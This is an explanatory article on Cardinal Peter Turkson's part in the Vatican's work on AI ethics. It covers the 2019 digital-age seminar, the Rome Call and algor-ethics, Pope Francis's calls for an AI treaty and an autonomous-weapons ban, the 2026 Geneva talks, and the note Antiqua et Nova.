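# Cardinal Peter Turkson on the Rome Call for AI Ethics and papal messages on AI

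## Turkson's Vatican roles, his 2019 seminar and the 2020 Rome Call

Peter Kodwo Appiah Turkson, a Catholic cardinal born in Ghana in 1948, has held senior posts in the Vatican since 2009 and has taken part in the Church's public work on artificial intelligence since at least 2019. In those years the Holy See, the Church's central government, issued or backed several texts on AI. The best known are the Rome Call for AI Ethics (2020), Pope Francis's peace message and his address to the G7 leaders (both 2024), and the long note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). Turkson wrote none of them in his own name. He convened meetings, gave speeches and at least once read out a pope's words, so it is easy to credit him with other people's positions.

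### His offices

Turkson trained as a biblical scholar and was Archbishop of Cape Coast before he moved to Rome. According to his official Vatican biography, *TURKSON Card. Peter Kodwo Appiah*, he became prefect, or head, of the new Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development on 1 January 2017 and has been prefect emeritus since 1 January 2022, so he still held the job when the Rome Call came out in 2020. A dicastery is a department of the Holy See, comparable to a ministry. "Integral human development" is the Catholic social teaching that progress must serve the whole person and all people, not only economic growth, which explains why a department concerned with poverty and peace took up digital technology.

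On 4 April 2022, Francis made Turkson chancellor of two Vatican academies. One is the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. The other is the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, which John Paul II founded in 1994 to promote the study of those subjects (Opiyo, *Cardinal Turkson Appointed Chancellor for Pontifical Academies of Sciences and Social Sciences*, 2022). Turkson's predecessor, the Argentine bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, had run both academies since 1998, according to Africanews' *Former top ranking African in Vatican appointed chancellor for 2 academies* (2022). Stanford University's speaker page, *Cardinal Peter K.A. Turkson* (2026), still listed him as chancellor in April 2026.

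A different body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, launched the Rome Call. It is the Vatican's bioethics academy and does not appear among Turkson's offices. Outsiders confuse these institutions, and even insiders have found the arrangement untidy. Bishop Paul Tighe, who helped to organise the 2019 seminar, said in the interview *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* that he hoped the Secretary of State's office would bring together all the Vatican's "players" on AI.

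None of Turkson's offices gives him power over companies or legislatures. A prefect or chancellor can choose a subject, bring together people who would not otherwise meet, and give the meeting some standing. Turkson's biography also lists him as a member of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, one of the two departments that issued *Antiqua et Nova*, but membership does not make him an author of what it publishes.

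### How much authority each kind of text carries

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church in his own name. It is among the most authoritative forms of ordinary papal teaching, and Catholics owe it serious assent, though being an encyclical does not make it infallible. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, devoted his first encyclical to the human person in the age of AI. A papal message, such as the annual one for the World Day of Peace, is also the pope's own teaching, but it is less solemn and written for a particular occasion.

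A dicastery's note ranks lower because officials write it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) is labeled a "Note" and carries the names of two dicasteries. Reuters, in Daily Sabah's *'Shadow of evil' AI can undermine foundations of society* (2025), reported that the two departments wrote it and Francis approved it. His approval gives the note more weight but does not make it his own writing.

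The Rome Call is a voluntary pledge, not an act of Church teaching, so a Catholic can think it badly drafted without being any less faithful. It commits only its signatories, and only in the way any public promise does.

All of this is authority inside the Church. Canon law also claims a wider right to speak. Santoro (2025), in *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, cites canon 747, under which the Church has the right to proclaim moral principles about the social order and to judge human affairs where fundamental rights or the salvation of souls require it. This right doesn't oblige companies to comply. A software firm can ignore an encyclical, just as it can ignore a pledge it never signed, and Fortune (2025) noted the Vatican's lack of regulatory power. Binding rules, whether laws or treaties, have to come from states.

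### The September 2019 seminar

Turkson's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development and the Pontifical Council for Culture held the seminar "The Common Good in the Digital Age" in Rome from 26 to 28 September 2019. About 100 people came to the Jesuit headquarters, among them technologists, ethicists and company representatives, according to the dicastery's *The Common Good in the Digital Age* (2019). The panellists from Silicon Valley included Mitchell Baker, co-founder of Mozilla, and Gavin Corn, who directed Facebook's cybersecurity law team, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, which also listed a session on peacebuilding and the future of warfare.

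Turkson opened the meeting on 26 September with a welcoming speech. He treated digital technology as a tool and said the question to settle was how to use it. He named three challenges. One was inequality between people who have access to data and the benefits drawn from it and people who do not. Another was what he called the "ironclad logic" of current technology. The last covered the future of work, peace, warfare and community life.

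The second challenge is hard to reconcile with his starting point. If technology is simply a tool, its effects depend on the person using it, and moral advice to that person should be enough. The phrase "ironclad logic" comes from *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, which argues that technology tends to draw everything into its own way of working. A manager who buys scheduling software may end up treating staff as interchangeable units without wanting to, because the software offers no other way to see them. On that view, advice to users comes too late and somebody has to change the design or the market that rewards it, but Turkson did not take the argument that far when he named the problem.

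As a remedy, Turkson hoped for an ethical consensus that could lead to guidelines. He did not ask for legislation, a treaty or a regulator. In a short video for the same event, he reasoned that all human beings share the same dignity, so protecting it and securing development for everyone provides the framework for the common good. That is a reason to care about unequal access to data, but it leaves open who should fix it.

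Francis received the participants the next day, and his words tend to appear in accounts of Turkson's views. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants in the Seminar* (Francis, 2019), the pope thanked Turkson and his co-host, Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, and described their goal as ethical criteria that people of very different backgrounds could share. His main example was the workplace robot, which could end dangerous and repetitive labour or could serve only to raise profits while thousands lose their jobs. He did not ask for legislation either. Both men were looking for agreed principles in September 2019, and another part of the Vatican produced a set five months later in the Rome Call.

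### The Rome Call

The Rome Call began in 2019, when Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, visited Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, to see whether the Church could support his work on new technologies. Paglia described the visit in an interview published by IHU (2024), a Brazilian Jesuit institute. He said Smith told him that Microsoft had some 50,000 engineers at its headquarters and that none of them had a clear idea where the machine's part should end and the human part begin. Paglia introduced Smith to the pope.

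The Rome Call was launched on 28 February 2020, at the close of the Academy's general assembly, in an auditorium near Saint Peter's. Francis was ill, so Paglia read his address. The first five signatories were Paglia, Smith, John Kelly III of IBM, Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for innovation. Cory Andrew Labrecque, an Academy member who attended, wrote in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* that the text went to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval but is "not an official document" of the Academy. The Academy hosted, promoted and signed the Call, but that does not make it the Academy's teaching.

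Turkson was not among the five signatories, and he is not known to have commented publicly on the Rome Call or its central idea, algor-ethics.

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is only a few pages long and has three parts. The part on ethics starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It requires technology to include every human being, to aim at the good of each and of all, and to care for the planet, and it adds that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. The part on education is about school curricula that join the humanities to science, and about lifelong learning, with offline services for the elderly while everything else moves online. The part on rights is the most specific. There the drafters proposed a "duty of explanation", encouraged new forms of regulation for risky technologies such as facial recognition, and set down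 six principles. The illustrations here are not in the original:

1. **Transparency.** AI systems must in principle be explainable. A patient whom a hospital's program puts low on a waiting list can find out which facts put her there.
2. **Inclusion.** The needs of all human beings count. A city that moves its benefits office online keeps a counter open for people who cannot use the website.
3. **Responsibility.** Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly. When a face-matching system leads police to the wrong man, a particular official has to answer for it.
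4. **Impartiality.** Systems must not create bias or act on it. A hiring tool that learned from twenty years of mostly male recruits must not mark women down.
5. **Reliability.** Systems must work dependably. A program that reads scans well in one hospital has to prove itself on the next hospital's machines before doctors there lean on it.
6. **Security and privacy.** A tutoring program keeps pupils' records away from thieves, and from advertisers too.

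The campaign now attributes a stronger commitment to the first signatories than the one they signed in 2020. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. On the campaign's website, in the Rome Call's *The call*, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them. The website's version of transparency is also stricter, with "explainable" in principle changed to "understandable to all".

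New signatories have joined the Rome Call in batches. On 10 January 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders, among them Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, signed alongside Catholic leaders. Francis greeted both men by name in the address published by the Vatican (2023). Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England on 30 April 2024, as the Indian Catholic paper Light of Truth reported. The largest batch came in Hiroshima that July, when eleven world religions were represented and sixteen new signatories joined, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The organisers also presented an addendum on generative AI there, and Cisco spoke as a member. The chipmaker Qualcomm joined in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce joined later, according to the news page of the Rome Call campaign. The Roya Institute, which works on human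 rights and discrimination, signed in January 2026.

### Algor-ethics, and what it would ask of a bank

Algor-ethics (also "algorethics") is the idea that ethical values should shape algorithms from their design onward. Its best-known advocate is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. *Algorethics*, the University of Notre Dame's announcement of a lecture by Benanti, dates the term to 2018. It describes a field that studies transparency, accountability and biased data so that society as a whole can examine how technology shapes its relationships. At the 2023 interfaith signing, Benanti compared AI to a car whose driver may know that the brakes work, and even how they work, but still have no idea where to go. Algor-ethics in his sense therefore covers a system's purpose as well as how well it is made.

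The Rome Call explains algor-ethics as ethics by design, which means that the principles become requirements before anyone writes the code. For example, a bank might want a program to screen loan applications by estimating how likely each applicant is to repay and refusing everyone below a cutoff. An ethics review at the end could only approve or reject this program.

Transparency comes first because the bank has a duty to explain its decisions. For each refusal, it must record which factors counted most and be able to tell the applicant in ordinary language, which may rule out some kinds of model. The Rome Call also says that a system's purpose should be understandable, so the bank has to disclose whether the program looks for people who will repay or for people who will pay the most in fees. Responsibility requires a loan officer with the authority to overturn the result and the time to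 look at the file.

Impartiality is harder, because deleting race from the data does little if postcode can stand in for it. The bank has to compare its mistakes across groups, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The design therefore needs a way to find out, such as lending to a small random sample of applicants just under the cutoff.

Then someone must decide what "bias" means. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from each of two districts, and 800 in the first and 600 in the second would repay. A program that predicted perfectly would approve 80% of applicants in the first district and 60% in the second, and applicants in the second could fairly ask why they get fewer loans. If the bank instead approves 70% in both, it must turn away at least 100 people in the first district who would have repaid and lend to at least 100 in the second who will not. Either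 policy could be called impartial. The Call's principle forbids bias without choosing between the two policies, so the bank or a regulator has to choose.

In a 2023 speech that Santoro quotes, Francis also said that a person's past behaviour should not be used to deny them the chance to change. He did not have banks in mind, but a designer could meet this requirement by setting an expiry date for old loan defaults.

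Systems of this kind already do harm. Kim Daniels, in SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), writes about Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who had paid her rent regularly for 16 years. A landlord's screening program, SafeRent, gave her a low score and she lost the flat. The program took no account of her payment record or of the housing voucher that would have covered part of the rent. It fails on transparency and probably on impartiality too. Louis got a remedy, however, through a lawsuit, which ended in a settlement in her favour.

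### The objection about enforcement

That case points to the main complaint against the Rome Call, which is that its text provides for no inspector, reporting duty, deadline or penalty. A company that signs gets a ceremony in Rome and an association with the pope, and the text provides no way to find out whether it then changes anything. A signature is evidence of a firm's care only if signing is harder for a careless firm than for a careful one, and here it is about equally easy for both. Critics of voluntary AI principles call the result "ethics washing" and add that a company can cite such a pledge when legislators propose something stricter.

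The Holy See's partnership with IBM was also awkward, because it might have to criticise the company in public. In the week of the Rome Call's launch, the Bambino Gesù hospital, which belongs to the Holy See, announced a joint AI project with IBM, Catholic News Agency reported. The project, a database for research into children's brain tumours and rare diseases, sounds worthwhile, and there is no sign that either the project or the Rome Call was a condition of the other.

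Labrecque, a sympathetic observer, ended his account of the launch by asking how the principles could influence industry when they seem to stand in the way of innovation and productivity. The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) noted that countries, companies and universities had already published lists of AI principles, and that ethics experts found the field fragmented. Giovanni Tridente, also writing in SettimanaNews, credits algor-ethics with bringing the Church into the debate early but thinks its vocabulary is no longer enough, because reality has outgrown it. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu wants policy to follow moral exhortation, and lists antitrust enforcement, regulation of autonomous weapons and public investment. He was writing about Leo's encyclical, not the Call.

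Defenders can reasonably answer part of this criticism, because the Call was never offered as a substitute for law. Its text describes legal regulation as "absolutely indispensable" in some cases, and Microsoft and IBM signed it. The Holy See cannot fine anyone, so a shared vocabulary is roughly what it can offer, and that vocabulary has spread. The Rome Call's *Algorethics at the UN* (2023) records that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, used the word "algorethics" before the UN General Assembly in September 2023 while announcing AI as a theme of Italy's G7 presidency. At Hiroshima, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, praised the Call as embodying the spirit that global AI governance needs, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, said in the Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026)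 that current debates give the Call "very strong confirmation".

This is fair evidence that politicians and diplomats picked up the language, but very weak evidence about companies, since most of it comes from people who sponsor the Call or spoke at its events. Dario Gil of IBM said at Hiroshima that delivering on commitments was "of paramount importance". A signatory could settle much of the argument by naming one product it changed or dropped because of the Call, but neither Gil nor the other executives who spoke at Hiroshima named one in their published statements.

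## The 2024 peace message and G7 address: a treaty, a weapons ban and human control

The Rome Call relied on its signatories to keep their promises. In December 2023 Pope Francis went further in his message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023). He wrote that it is not enough to presume that the people who design algorithms will act ethically, and he urged states to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He kept algor-ethics, the Rome Call's central idea, as an approach to design, while the treaty was for designers, or their employers, who would not follow that approach voluntarily.

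Francis starts from the claim that technology is not neutral. The people who direct research and production build their own values into the result, and an AI system's effects also depend on what its owners want from it. He listed decisions that such systems might come to make, including who gets a mortgage, a job, asylum or social assistance. A faulty program repeats its error in every office that runs it, whereas a prejudiced official harms only the people he or she deals with. Advice to users does not address such harm, so somebody outside the company has to set rules.

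Because AI operates on a global scale, Francis wanted international organisations to help states reach agreements on it and enforce them. These agreements would sit alongside each state's own regulation.

Cardinal Michael Czerny, Turkson's successor at the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, presented the message to the press on 14 December 2023. In *The 2024 Peace Message*, Czerny (2023) contrasted AI with a hammer, whose good or bad effects depend on the intentions of its user, not its maker. He also asked for "binding treaties", a looser formula than the pope's single treaty.

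### The G7 address

On 14 June 2024 Francis spoke to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. Early in the address, *An exciting and fearsome tool* (Francis, 2024), he called AI "above all else a tool" and said that whether it helps or harms depends on how it is used. This sounds much like the comparison of AI to a hammer, which Czerny had rejected six months earlier.

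Francis then retracted most of this. He said that a knife is under the control of the person holding it, whereas AI can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make its own choices to reach a goal. Later in the speech he added that no innovation is neutral, because every technology enables some people to do certain things and prevents others from doing different ones. These remarks are easier to reconcile with his calling AI a tool if he meant that it should be one, rather than that it already is. Eight days later, in *Audience with participants in the International Conference*, Francis (2024) insisted that AI must remain a tool in human hands.

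Francis then distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which takes practical wisdom, which Francis called by its Greek name, *phronesis*. For example, a program can choose the fastest of four roads for an ambulance, but someone has to decide whether to send the only ambulance to a distant farm or keep it in town.

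Even if the program could handle that as well, given a number for each minute of delay and each life at risk, the person who chose those numbers would have made the decision. So the distinction holds, though that person may be a programmer who chose them months earlier and has never seen the town. Francis had warned in the peace message that technology can conceal who is responsible in this way.

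Some of his technical claims are weaker. He told the G7 that generative AI searches big data, rearranges what it finds and develops no new analyses or concepts. But language models mostly produce text from patterns learned in training, without looking up stored passages, and the claim that they develop no new analyses fits today's models even less well than those of 2024. His case for human control does not depend on either claim, because it is about who should make a decision and answer for it.

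### What human control asks of a judge

Francis's main example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence in home confinement. The software predicts whether the prisoner will commit the same crime again. It uses the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and it may have access to ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Even an unpaid parking fine from years ago could count against the prisoner. Francis feared that courts would in practice let the software make the final decision about a person's future.

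Suppose the program is perfectly calibrated and gives each of 100 prisoners a 60% risk of reoffending. About 60 of them will reoffend and about 40 will not, and the judge cannot tell from the score which are which. Francis said that a machine cannot take into account people's capacity to surprise us, but in one sense the program does, because its score allows for the 40 who surprise us by not reoffending. It cannot settle whether 60% is too high a risk when the crime was shoplifting and the man has children at home, which is a decision in Francis's sense.

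A judge might receive forty such files in an afternoon, each with a score at the top and a line for her signature at the bottom. If she signs all forty as the program recommends, the records will still show that a human decided every case.

Real control would require much more. The judge has to see what raised the score, so that she can disregard the parking fine. She needs information that the program lacks, perhaps from a hearing with the prisoner or from a guard who has known him for three years, because otherwise she can only agree or guess. She also needs time to use that information. The hardest condition to meet may be that she can disagree with the score without wrecking her career. A sensible judge will follow the score, because newspapers will print it if she releases a high-scoring man who then robs someone, while nobody will find out if she keeps a harmless man in prison.

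A court could test whether its judges are in control by counting how often they depart from the program's score, but a low count proves little, because judges should often agree with a good program. The court would learn more by having judges write down a provisional view before they see the score, or by adding a few files with deliberately wrong scores and checking how many the judges catch.

A serious objection to this, which Francis did not address at the G7, is that judges have their own prejudices, and a judge who overrides a good program may well make more mistakes than the program would. The best reply is probably that a prisoner can demand reasons from a judge, appeal her ruling and get an answer from somebody who could have ruled otherwise. It is debatable whether that is worth some extra errors, and the answer may be different for a prison sentence than for a parking permit.

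### The case for a weapons ban

Francis was firmest about AI in war. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told the G7 leaders, and he asked them to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a human target without a person making that decision, and ultimately ban their use. In the peace message he had asked only for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems, arguing that an autonomous weapon can never be morally responsible because moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms.

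That argument is incomplete. A landmine is not morally responsible either, and people blame whoever laid it. A defender of autonomous weapons can likewise argue that the commander who launches a drone is responsible for what it does.

But the commander might instead send the drone over a valley for six hours with instructions to attack anyone carrying a rifle, and in the fifth hour it might find a shepherd with one. The commander is responsible for the launch, but neither he nor anyone else has judged whether this man is a fighter. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training and humanitarian worker writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), objects that a human may authorise the deployment, but nobody chooses the particular death when it happens. Many supporters of a ban would readily accept that the same objection applies to landmines.

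*AI weapons should never be used in war says Vatican* (Kosloski, 2026) quotes a different objection from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said that today's leading systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. His objection weakens as models become more reliable. Francis's does not, which also makes it hard to accept. Even if a machine someday killed fewer bystanders than a frightened young soldier would, Francis's rule would still forbid it to choose its targets. Anyone who judges weapons only by the number of innocent dead will then reject the rule.

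### Turkson's part in 2024

Turkson's AI events that year were conferences at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, where he was chancellor. The first, on 23 and 24 May, was about human flourishing and technology. The programme from Humanity 2.0, the nonprofit behind the event, lists him for the opening address and closing remarks. Our Sunday Visitor's *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference* (2024) has a photograph of him speaking but quotes seven other participants. One was Keyun Ruan, chief information security officer at Google's parent company, Alphabet, who asked why anyone needs AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in every area. She said that far less was being spent on ethics and on aligning such systems than on building them.

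In September the academy held its biennial assembly on AI and the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity reshapes the Earth's systems. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' programme, *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (2024), lists Turkson as scheduled to welcome the members and give a twenty-minute talk called "Religion, the sciences and the Anthropocene". Others, including Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, took the AI sessions. The French and German embassies organised a panel on AI regulation in collaboration with the academy, and Turkson was not listed as a speaker.

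In his prepared address to the assembly, *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2024), Francis thanked Turkson and the academy's president, Joachim von Braun, and said the academy was working "to propose appropriate regulations" for AI. He was describing the academy's work, and it would be a stretch to read this as a proposal by Turkson himself.

Turkson is not known to have commented publicly in 2024 on the peace message, the G7 address or autonomous weapons. The nearest comparison is his 2019 seminar speech, where he hoped for guidelines, which are much weaker than a treaty. But Francis also asked for no more than that in 2019, so the speech is not evidence that Turkson disagreed with the pope's later position. Arguing for a weapons ban at the United Nations was also not his job as chancellor, since the Holy See has its own diplomats there.

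### What a treaty would cover, and who would check

Francis wanted a treaty on AI "in its many forms", which taken literally covers everything from mortgage software to armed drones. A single treaty would be very hard to write, because wrongful mortgage refusals and wrongful bombings need different rules and different courts.

The Holy See's diplomats have pressed for a narrower legally binding instrument, on autonomous weapons. *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (National Catholic Register, 2024) reports that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's permanent observer to the UN in Geneva, asked a UN expert group for one on 26 August 2024. He also asked for an immediate moratorium on the weapons' development and use until then.

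Owuamanam suggests that such an instrument could prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can reliably predict or control, along with any system designed to target people, and strictly regulate other autonomous weapons. A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles would probably be legal under strict conditions, but the drone over the valley would be banned.

Verification is the weak point of a ban on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot see whether a drone needs an operator's approval to attack, because that depends largely on its software. An update could remove the requirement without changing how the drone looks. A treaty could require armies to log who approved each strike and to hand over the log after a suspicious one, but the army under suspicion would keep the logs itself. Francis did not say in either the peace message or the G7 address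 who would verify compliance.

This partly explains why major powers resist new rules. A government that expects its rival to cheat undetected would put itself at a disadvantage by complying. According to the National Catholic Register, Israel, China, Russia and the United States are among the countries reportedly investing heavily in weapons with autonomous capabilities. Crux reported that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the armed services a memo on speeding up their use of AI. Opponents of new rules also argue that the laws of war already apply to any weapon, whether a person or a machine aims it.

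The Holy See has mainly answered that states should act early. Balestrero's predecessor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, told a UN conference in 2018 that states had to act promptly to prevent an arms race, as the Catholic Herald (2025) recalled. Owuamanam cites the precedent of blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995 before their use had spread. That ban has no inspectors either, so a treaty without them may still help by making firms reluctant to build a weapon and giving prosecutors a rule to apply.

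Still, the ban on blinding lasers is a limited precedent, because armies gave up little by accepting it. They will be more reluctant to give up drones that need no radio link, which keep working when the enemy jams the signal. It may also be late for prevention. Owuamanam cites a report that in Libya in 2020 a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, attacked retreating fighters without a human authorising the strike.

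### The Geneva talks in November 2026

States have argued about these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, after a vote of 166 to 3 a year earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and reported that Pope Leo XIV had renewed the demand for human control over lethal force in his first encyclical.

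The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW's review conference that November was the obvious place to at least start one. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported such a treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish negotiations within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

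The majority then conceded the wording in stages. Løvold (2026) traces the drafts through the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A proposed "protocol", which would have been binding, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, but it left the instrument's legal force open. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The conference closed before dawn on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

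Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Either country can use its veto again when the CCW takes up the new instrument.

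Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. In 1997 a large group of countries did this when they agreed outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel landmines, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could come fairly quickly, but it would not bind several of the countries most able to build such weapons. It would at least give courts and arms makers in signatory countries a rule to follow, which the Geneva text does not.

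## Turkson at Davos, Antiqua et Nova and the Vatican's AI work to 2026

On 23 January 2025, seven months after Francis asked the G7 leaders to ban autonomous weapons, Turkson read out a milder message from the pope on AI at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland, as Brussels Signal's *Pope Francis* (2025) reported. Cyprus Mail's *Pope decries crisis of truth in AI message to Davos forum* (2025) noted that he was reading on the pope's behalf. The Vatican published the message the same day over Francis's signature, so its claims are the pope's rather than Turkson's.

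### What Francis told Davos

In *Message of the Holy Father to the Executive President*, Francis (2025) wrote that AI's results are "almost indistinguishable from those of human beings" and could affect a "growing crisis of truth in the public forum". He did not explain how, but two Vatican departments did five days later in the note *Antiqua et Nova*. An AI system may produce something false by accident, called hallucination, or a person may use it to make a deepfake, a fabricated image or recording of somebody.

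A forged recording of a minister taking a bribe will fool some voters. Once everyone knows how easy such recordings are to forge, a minister who really did take a bribe can dismiss the genuine recording as a fake. Software that detects forgeries would help the voters who were fooled, but voters who now doubt everything would also have to trust whoever runs the software.

Francis also wrote that "human dignity must never be violated for the sake of efficiency". Suppose a clinic has 40 appointment slots a day, and eight of its patients need an interpreter and take two slots each. If it sees those eight, it has room for 24 others, or 32 patients in total. Scheduling software set to maximise the number of patients would turn the eight away and book 40 others.

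Francis's rule forbids this, because the gain comes from dismissing eight people as not worth the time. The rule can't mean that efficiency is bad in general, since a badly run clinic also leaves sick people untreated. It is less helpful if the clinic keeps all eight patients but makes them wait until Tuesday, when an interpreter comes in anyway.

Francis wanted governments and businesses to exercise "due diligence and vigilance" by evaluating each use of AI in its own context and responding as its effects become clearer. Under the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them. For example, a school can decide whether its pupils may write essays with a chatbot, but only a legislature can force the chatbot's seller to reveal what it does with the pupils' data.

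To executives, due diligence means the checks a buyer makes before taking over a company, and a buyer who finds hidden debts can withdraw. Francis did not say what a firm should do if its evaluation goes badly but the product is making money. He also did not ask for a treaty or a weapons ban at Davos, though he had already asked for both elsewhere. Wooden (2025), in *AI is human creation that must be controlled by humans, pope says*, reported that Francis repeated his concern about AI in weapons and health care, but the published message mentions neither.

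### Turkson's own words at Davos

The World Economic Forum's *How Davos 2025 uncovered three big moments for religion, spirituality and values* quotes two of Turkson's own remarks. He said that the world "belongs not only to us" and that people must pass it on "not as a desert, but as a thriving ecosystem". He also wanted progress to be "guided by the moral compass of our shared humanity".

Turkson did not mention AI in either remark. The first is an argument about what people owe later generations, and he did not apply it to data centres or anything else in computing. The second is so general that people who want binding rules and people who want no rules at all could both agree with it.

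The World Economic Forum also reports that the pope's message closed with an appeal describing AI as a tool that human intelligence created and that needs human guidance. The appeal is not in the Vatican's text, which ends with good wishes and a blessing. Turkson may have added it while speaking, or the forum's writer may have been paraphrasing.

### How the message relates to Antiqua et Nova

Francis dated the Davos message 14 January 2025, the day he approved *Antiqua et Nova*. The Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and its Dicastery for Culture and Education issued the note on 28 January. Their prefects, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it along with two secretaries, including Bishop Tighe of the 2019 seminar, but Turkson did not.

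Much of the message matches the note almost word for word. Both describe AI as an "extraordinary technological achievement capable of imitating certain outputs" of human intelligence, and as a product of that intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Their passages on efficiency, subsidiarity and the crisis of truth are also similar. Whoever drafted the message most likely had the finished note. Turkson therefore presented part of the note's argument five days before its release, but he was reading the pope's message aloud, and the overlap is not evidence that he helped write either text.

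Francis's Davos message adapts the wording of *Antiqua et Nova* for its audience. The note says it is crucial to know how to evaluate applications of AI but does not say who should do this, whereas Francis gave the task to governments and businesses. He also called the word "intelligence" a misnomer for AI, while the note says only that it can prove misleading. The message omits the note's long account of the human mind and its section on war.

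### What the note means by intelligence

AI researchers usually define intelligence by performance. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine counts as intelligent if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* objects that this measures only whether the machine gives suitable responses, however it produces them. In the Catholic tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person. The document takes from Thomas Aquinas a distinction between *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement.

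*Antiqua et Nova* then describes human intelligence as embodied, relational and open to truth. It is embodied because body and soul form a single nature, and a person's mind develops through the senses, emotions and experiences such as illness. It is relational because people learn with and through others. Openness to truth means that people want to know why things are as they are, even when the answer has no practical use, and for a believer this search ends in God. AI performs tasks by computing over data. A language model trained on thousands of accounts of funerals can write movingly about grief without having experienced it.

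The dicasteries care about the definition because they fear that people who equate intelligence with performance will start valuing one another by performance too. By that measure, a program that outscores an old man with dementia would be worth more than he is. They answer that human dignity comes from creation in the image of God, and that people keep it even when they can't exercise their abilities. This is a good answer, but it doesn't depend on their definition of intelligence, since someone could define intelligence purely by performance and still hold that the old man's worth has nothing to do with it.

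Few would dispute that AI lacks a human life, but it follows that AI cannot think only if thinking requires a body and relationships. Philosophers who define the mind by what it does deny that. In a footnote, the dicasteries add that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, would remain merely "functional" even if it appeared truly intelligent. No behaviour could then count against their view. This is allowed in metaphysics, but it means the view can't predict what machines will be able to do. Their picture of "narrow" systems, each designed for a limited job such as translating or classifying images, is already outdated, because general-purpose models now do many of those jobs.

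### Responsibility, regulation and war

*Antiqua et Nova* argues that only human beings are moral agents, so people must answer for decisions they make with AI, and there must be accountability at every stage. For example, a company might sell a program for calculating drug doses that works badly for children, a hospital might buy it without checking, and a doctor might follow it. Each would have done something wrong, and each could blame the other two. The document calls for regulation to keep every legal entity involved accountable, which would at least stop the company and the hospital from leaving the doctor to take all the blame. It also says that people, never AI, should make treatment decisions.

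*Antiqua et Nova* asks for careful regulation of misinformation and for regulators to watch over surveillance. It does not say what powers these regulators should have, and its main text does not repeat Francis's call for a binding international treaty.

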